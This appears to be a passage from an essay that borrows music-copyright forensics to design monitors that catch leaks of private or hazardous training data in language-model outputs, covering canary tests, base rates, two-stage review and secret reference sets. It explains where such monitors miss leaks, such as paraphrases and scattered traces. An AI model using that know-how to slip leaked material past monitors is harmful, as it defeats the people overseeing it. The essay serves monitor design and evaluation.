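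Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can check whether it does worse when test questions are reworded. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found an average drop of 5.1 percentage points across six models. But one model improved by 8.9 points, so rewording can also make questions easier, and a small drop is weak evidence that a model memorized the original questions.

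### Private records and synthetic text

An organization that can't publish private records may train a model on them and release records the model invents. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who has only the invented records can tell that a particular private record was in the training data.

They used film reviews and news articles in place of private records. For each test they prepared 1,000 marker texts, called canaries, and added about half of them, chosen at random, to the training data. In the main comparison, each added canary appeared twelve times. They trained a model on the result and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were originals. They then tried three ways of telling which canaries the model had seen:

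- **Shared words.** Measure how many words the canary shares with the synthetic texts most like it.
- **Similar meaning.** Measure how close the canary's embedding is to those of the nearest synthetic texts.
- **Word pairs.** Count how often each word follows another across the whole synthetic collection, then calculate how probable those counts make the canary.

In each case, they compared the score with scores from four reference models whose training data they knew. For canaries that came from the same kind of text as the training data, the chance of ranking a canary the model had seen above one it hadn't was:

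| Method | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Similar meaning | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Word pairs | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Direct access to the model's probabilities | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Looking for the most similar output, as a musicologist looks for the most similar song, worked only slightly better than guessing, which scores 0.5. Comparing word pairs worked better because the evidence was spread thinly over the whole collection. In one test, an average of 29.6 of a canary's two-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Longer matches were rare in both cases. A private record can therefore leave a trace in a collection even if no single output looks like a copy.

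At a false positive rate of 1%, the word-pair method caught only 4% to 10% of the canaries, even with sixteen repetitions. A detection shows that a record was in the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The record's presence alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

Very unusual canaries were easy to detect with access to the model but hard to detect from its synthetic text, because the model rarely generated anything like them. This makes musicologists' preference for rare elements harder to apply. A rare match is strong evidence, but its absence from ordinary outputs doesn't show that the model no longer retains the source.

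### Filtration would discard the secret

Filtration sets facts aside, and Chen and colleagues count a model's ability to answer questions about a novel as a benefit. The smaller Llama 3 model scored 18.6 out of 100 on this ability, and the larger one scored 40.0. If the source were a medical file, the same answers would leak private information. PSALM would score two texts that describe the same events in different styles as dissimilar on writing style and narrative voice. That may be right for a novelist, but it would miss a paraphrase of the ferryman's letter.

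A developer could reverse the filter by listing the facts in a private source and checking each output for them, regardless of wording. The event lists in CopyBench already work much like this. But an output must share more than five events with a novel to count as copying it, while someone could find the key from a single fact about the plank.

Lowering the cutoff to one match would cause many more false alarms. When Chen and colleagues compared their event checker with human annotators, about a third of the events it reported weren't in the story. Their figures imply that it wrongly reports about one in ten absent events. If the errors are independent and the list has twenty items, an innocent story has about a 1% chance of having at least six false matches but an 88% chance of having at least one. With a cutoff of one, the checker could make no more than about one error in 2,000 checks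 if it were to wrongly flag only 1% of innocent texts.

Listing facts also works better for a letter than for a hazardous procedure, where facts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Someone who understands the procedure would have to decide which combinations are dangerous.

### Searching millions of sources

A copyright case starts with two named songs, because somebody has already noticed a resemblance. A monitor that checks a chatbot's answers has to find the source first, unless it uses a content classifier. In ISACL's tests, the lookup always succeeded because the database stored every test prompt beside the correct next passage. In real data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest match was a true duplicate for only 28% of the problems in one programming benchmark. They had to check up to 100 matches in each of five datasets to find duplicates for 76%.

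False matches also accumulate with the number of comparisons, as they do when a provider searches its own logs. If an operator compares every output with a million sources and wants to flag no more than 1% of innocent outputs, the false-match rate per comparison must be about 1 in 100 million or lower, assuming independent errors.

Leaks are also rare among ordinary outputs. In the court cases that Yuan and colleagues studied, melodic identity at its best cutoff flagged 78% of the infringing songs and 27% of the others. Imagine a text monitor with the same accuracy, checking a million outputs of which 1,000 contain leaks. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows lower the false positive rate without changing the share of leaks caught:

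| False positive rate | Leaks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 780 | 269,730 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 780 | 999 | 44% |

The first row is too pessimistic. A monitor should raise false alarms far less often on ordinary traffic than melodic identity did on court cases, because litigated pairs are harder to judge than ordinary ones and most chatbot answers don't resemble anyone's secrets. But even with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about thirteen false alarms for each leak it caught, and it would still miss 220 leaks.

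Checking in two steps would help. Suppose a fast search keeps 95% of the leaks and 1% of the innocent outputs, which leaves 950 leaks and 9,990 innocent outputs. A slower judge then flags 90% of the remaining leaks and 5.5% of the remaining innocent outputs, the highest false positive rate Spiesberger and colleagues found for their judge. The final list would have 855 leaks and 549 false alarms, so about 61% of the flags would be correct.

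The innocent outputs that reach the judge are the ones that most resemble a secret, just as the songs that reach court are unusually alike. Developers should therefore test the judge on outputs like these. Testing it only on random pairs, like those in the exam-question experiment, would overstate the system's accuracy.

### References that must stay secret

A musicologist can print both melodies in a report for the other side's expert to compare note by note, but a developer can't publish a collection of weapons instructions or medical records to let outsiders check its monitor. Even a single flagged example, or a good explanation of why the monitor flagged it, may reveal the private or hazardous text.

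Secrecy is less of a problem for exact matching. A developer can share hashes of long passages, which other companies can use to check for the same passages without being able to read them. Detecting paraphrases without revealing the source is harder because a useful check has to represent what the source means, and a detailed description of a dangerous procedure may be nearly as harmful as the procedure.

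Approved reviewers could inspect the real material in a secure setting and publish only error rates. Researchers can also test a monitor on invented secrets that they can publish in full, such as Hubble's made-up biographies and the canaries in film reviews. But the choice of stand-ins affects the result. Meeus and colleagues found that very unusual canaries, which are standard for testing models directly, make leakage through synthetic text look smaller than it is. A monitor that performs well on the ferryman's letter might do worse on real medical notes, so approved reviewers should repeat part of the test on the real material.

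### The cost of a miss

A developer should act on much weaker evidence of a hazardous leak than a court needs to award damages for a copied song. The songwriter loses money if the court misses the copying, but people may die if a monitor misses instructions for a weapon.

Suppose a missed leak costs *L* times as much as a false alarm. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the chance that it is correct is greater than:

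> 1 ÷ (1 + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard of proof in an American civil case. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%. The monitor with 269,730 false alarms could be worth using in that case, because about 0.3% of its flags are correct, which is above the threshold.

This assumes that a false alarm does little harm, which depends on how the system handles flagged requests. If it refuses them all, more than a quarter of users' requests fail, including those of chemists and doctors with good reasons to ask. If a person reviews each flag for one minute, the false alarms alone take about 4,500 hours. An extra automatic check is much less of a burden, so it makes sense to examine a request further on weak evidence but refuse it only on stronger evidence.

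Private information needs more than one threshold. A leaked film preference may cause mild embarrassment, while a leaked address can endanger someone hiding from a violent partner. A single similarity threshold would treat both leaks alike, so the monitor would also need some estimate of the harm.

### What can carry over

These differences rule out copying a musicologist's cutoffs or copyright's rule about facts. Some working habits look more promising:

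- **Describe before comparing.** A musicologist transcribes both songs before looking for matches. A reviewer of text could list what an output reveals before seeing the suspected source. Otherwise, someone who already knows about the pear tree may read it into a vague phrase about a garden.
- **Search the prior art.** If thousands of public pages say that people hide keys under planks, an output that says so is weak evidence of a leak. The search mustn't automatically clear the output, though, because a public fact can still do harm when someone joins it to a private one.
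- **Give reasons.** The reviewer identifies the passages that match, so that another authorized person can check them.

Some AI developers already use parts of this approach. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer that looks for copied test problems. The reviewer must read both descriptions in full, treat similarity scores as "retrieval signals, not conclusions", and give evidence for a verdict of clean, contaminated or uncertain. The "uncertain" verdict is useful because the monitor can send those cases to a person.

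The exam-question experiments support having a judge read both texts, but they don't show that any of the three habits makes the judge more accurate. A trial could test each habit separately:

1. The organizers write several hundred fictional letters and harmless procedures, and choose a secret detail at random for each one, such as the number of a plank. They paraphrase, translate or summarize some of them, and have other writers produce texts on the same subjects without seeing the originals.
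2. Readers who have seen only the new text try to answer a question about the secret. If they can reliably give the right answer, the text counts as a leak.
3. Other people and AI models review the texts for leaks. For each review, the organizers decide at random whether to require a description beforehand, whether to require a prior art search, and whether to require written reasons.
4. Some batches contain many leaks and others only 1%, and the reviewers don't know which they have. The organizers record the leaks caught, the false alarms and the time each review takes.

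The trial would need about 4,600 reviews of innocent texts, half done with a given habit and half without it, to reliably tell a 1% false positive rate from a 2% rate. The same reviews could test all three habits, because the organizers would assign each habit independently. Approved reviewers could then repeat a smaller version with real private and hazardous material. If a habit neither increased the number of leaks caught nor reduced false alarms in either version, developers could drop it and use the time to check more outputs.
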